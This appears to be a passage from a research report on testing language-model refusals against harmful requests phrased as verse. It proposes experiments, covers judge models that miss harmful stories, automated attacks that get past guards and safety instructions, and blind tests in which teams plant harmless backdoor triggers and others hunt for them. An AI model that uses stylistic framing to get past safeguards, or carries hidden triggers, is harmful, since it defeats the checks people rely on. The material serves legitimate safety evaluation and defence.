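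The style of an answer also affects judges. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in other styles. Human labels hardly changed. But when the answers read like stories, the judge from the HarmBench benchmark missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. WildGuard's misses rose from 2% to 12%, while Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged a few more harmless answers. The smaller changes are uncertain because only 50 of the answers were harmful. In another test, the HarmBench judge's misses rose to 94% as the researchers attached longer harmless passages to the harmful answers.

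If a model answers poems in a more literary style or at greater length, such a judge could therefore make verse look *safer* than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method, and correcting the results when the errors differ. Their formula for the expected measured rate can be turned around:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

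Suppose a judge, checked against human labels, catches 90% of unsafe answers to verse but wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. If it flags 27% of all answers to verse, the corrected unsafe rate is (0.27 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 10%. The correction is only as accurate as the labels, and a small sample of them makes the corrected rate much less certain.

### Separating verse from wording

Existing verse benchmarks changed form and wording together. A two-by-two experiment would separate them by writing every request in four versions, crossing prose or verse with explicit or neutral words. Here is a harmless request in all four:

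| | Explicit | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | I have no yeast to make my bread rise. How can I bake with what is in my kitchen? | I don't have the thing that makes a loaf rise. How can I bake with what is in my kitchen? |
| Verse | I have no yeast to make my bread expand. / How can I bake with what I have on hand? | I lack the thing that makes a loaf expand. / How can I bake with what I have on hand? |

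The neutral versions avoid the telltale word but are still literal. If they used metaphor, the experiment would again change two things at once.

This experiment is a proposal. The closest published work is the word-swapping test by Sorokoletova and colleagues, but its 30 pairs are too few to measure moderate effects. With 5 changes in 30 pairs, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 35%. With 60 changes in 400 pairs, the range would be about 12% to 19%.

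Write PE, PN, VE and VN for the four versions, with P or V for prose or verse and E or N for explicit or neutral. The total rise from explicit prose to neutral verse then splits into three parts:

$$r_{VN}-r_{PE}=\underbrace{(r_{VE}-r_{PE})}_{\text{verse alone}}+\underbrace{(r_{PN}-r_{PE})}_{\text{wording alone}}+\underbrace{(r_{VN}-r_{PN}-r_{VE}+r_{PE})}_{\text{extra effect of the combination}}$$

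Suppose the rates for PE, PN, VE and VN were 5%, 15%, 15% and 40%. The total rise from PE to VN would be 35 points. Verse alone would account for 10 of them, neutral wording alone for another 10, and the combination for the remaining 15.

In their pure forms, two of the accounts of the effect predict the same pattern, and each of the others predicts a different one. The rates below are invented.

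| Account | PE, % | PN, % | VE, % | VN, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording does the work | 5 | 40 | 5 | 40 |
| Refusal training does not reach verse | 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| The model learned verse as a cue to answer | 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Someone planted verse as a trigger | 5 | 5 | 95 | 95 |

The most informative version of the prompt is verse that states the request explicitly. If models refuse it as reliably as they refuse explicit prose, verse has no effect of its own on refusal.

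The experiment can't show whether a model answers harmful requests in verse because its training included too few refusals in verse or because it learned to treat verse as a cue to answer. To tell these apart, researchers would have to fine-tune copies of a model on the same number of refusals in verse but different numbers of harmless requests in verse. If the model learned verse as a cue, more harmless poems should make it answer more of the harmful ones. Copies with fewer harmless poems would need extra harmless prose, so that every copy is fine-tuned on the same amount of harmless data.

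A high rate of failure to refuse harmful requests in verse doesn't prove that someone planted a trigger. The best evidence would come from testing a copy of the model trained without the suspected data. If that copy refuses the same poems, the data caused the failure. Outsiders rarely have such a copy of a commercial model.

### Holding out whole families of forms

A developer who trains a model to refuse harmful requests in rhymed couplets might test it on sonnets. The test poems would be new, but the model could pass if it had only learned to be cautious about rhyme. A stronger test uses held-out forms from other families. A model trained on rhymed verse should be tested on legal register, and on a language and a script that were absent from its refusal training. The model still needs to have seen these forms in pretraining, or it won't understand the requests.

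Fomin's work on detecting malicious prompts shows that testing a classifier on prompts from its training datasets can overstate its performance. He combined 18 datasets and trained simple classifiers on the internal states of language models. He then scored them by AUC, the share of pairs in which a classifier ranks a malicious prompt above a harmless one. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the AUC for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.996. When he held out each dataset from training in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912, which means the share of misranked pairs rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, the AUC fell by between 0.08 and 0.165.

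This seems to be because the classifiers partly learned to recognize the datasets. Another classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, and 11 of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognizing the dataset was often enough to classify the prompt. Standard techniques for making classifiers generalize did not close the gap.

If DeepSeek-R1 writes every harmful training poem and people write the harmless ones, a model could learn to refuse DeepSeek-R1's style of poetry. A good test should therefore hold out writers as well as forms, and include harmful and harmless poems by the same writers.

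A developer could also measure how much training on other forms helps. This is a proposal that adapts Fomin's method. For a family k, such as legal register, train one model on every family except k and another on every family including k, then calculate

$$\text{transfer}_k=\frac{r_k^{\text{before}}-r_k^{\text{without }k}}{r_k^{\text{before}}-r_k^{\text{with }k}}$$

Suppose that unsafe answers in legal register start at 40%, fall to 25% after training on the other families, and fall to 5% when the training includes legal register. Transfer is then 15/35, or 43%. A value near 100% would mean that the model learned something general, at least for that family, and a value near zero would mean that each family needs its own examples. In a small published test of this kind, Klerings and colleagues used commands and conditionals and found very little transfer.

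Training against one problem can also make another worse. Gautam and colleagues trained a model against one failure at a time and tested it on several others. One version of consistency training almost eliminated sycophancy but raised the score for agitated replies to repeated rejection from 4.5 to 5.9 on a ten-point scale. A test of form should likewise report each held-out family separately, since an average could hide one that got worse.

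Testing with only one kind of attack can also rank defenses in the wrong order. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several safeguards against two kinds of automated attack: a genetic search, which repeatedly alters the most successful prompts, and a language model that writes attacks. The genetic search got past a guard model 3% of the time and past a safety instruction added to the prompt 75% of the time. The language model's attacks reversed that ranking, getting past the guard 19% of the time and past the instruction 7% of the time. The genetic search had a median of 720 attempts per request, compared with 24 for the language model, so a shortage of attempts doesn't explain its low success against the guard.

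Once a benchmark is public, developers can train on the forms it was meant to hold out, deliberately or by accident. An independent tester could keep some forms secret until the developer has finished training, and replace them after each use. For commercial models, outsiders would still have to rely on the developer to say which forms the model was trained on.

### Blind tests with harmless planted triggers

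In tests for planted triggers, the people who try to remove a trigger often know too much about it. The defenders in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, for example, knew the planted behavior. In a blind test, one team plants a harmless behavior and another tries to find or remove it without knowing the trigger.

Most of this has precedents. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes an earlier protocol in which red teams trained models with hidden objectives and blue teams with different levels of access tried to discover those objectives. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists dedicated test-and-evaluation teams from four institutions for a US intelligence research program on detecting planted triggers. *ToxScreen* (2026) supplies poisoned models and clean twins for testing defenses. One of its triggers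 is a style, Gen Z slang.

The behavior planted in Gaperon-8B is harmless and easy to measure. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* explains that researchers can track how strongly the model favors French over English words after the trigger. But the researchers already know the trigger. No one seems to have published a blind test of a removal method with a harmless trigger based on verse, register or script.

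To run such a test, an organizing team could prepare 20 copies of a model and toss a coin for each one to decide whether to poison it. In the poisoned copies, a form such as biblical English would make the model add a sentence about the weather or reply in French. The organizers would train the other copies on the same biblical prompts with ordinary answers, so that a testing team couldn't identify the poisoned copies just by noticing which models had seen a lot of biblical English.

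The testing team receives the 20 models without the training data and names the poisoned ones. Someone guessing at random would get at least 15 right only about 2% of the time. The team also says what it thinks each trigger is, and returns a repaired version of every model. The organizers then measure how much of the backdoor is left, using the clean twin as the baseline that Shen and colleagues recommended:

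$$\text{share remaining}=\frac{s_{\text{repaired}}-s_{\text{clean}}}{s_{\text{poisoned}}-s_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here s is the trigger success rate. If s is 95% in the poisoned model, 2% in the clean twin and 10% after repair, about 9% of the backdoor remains. Clean models almost never add an irrelevant sentence about the weather, so this design avoids the high baselines that make style triggers in classifiers hard to assess. The organizers should also check that the repaired models still understand biblical English, because a method that destroys this ability would also remove the trigger.

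The way organizers plant the behavior can make the test too easy. *AuditBench* (2026), which built a set of models for comparing auditing methods, found that models with planted behaviors often admitted them when asked directly, so it trained the models further to resist such questions. A blind test should therefore include several planting methods. It should also include several behaviors, since a scanner that looks for one fixed sentence could find the weather report but miss a switch to French.

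Success with harmless triggers might not carry over to harmful ones, because a trigger that unlocks harmful answers may depend on different parts of a model than one that adds a remark about rain. Organizers could partly address this by planting a trigger for refusal, so that the model declines ordinary requests for recipes when they are written in biblical English. That behavior is harmless, but it involves the same decision an attacker would want to control, which is whether the model refuses.
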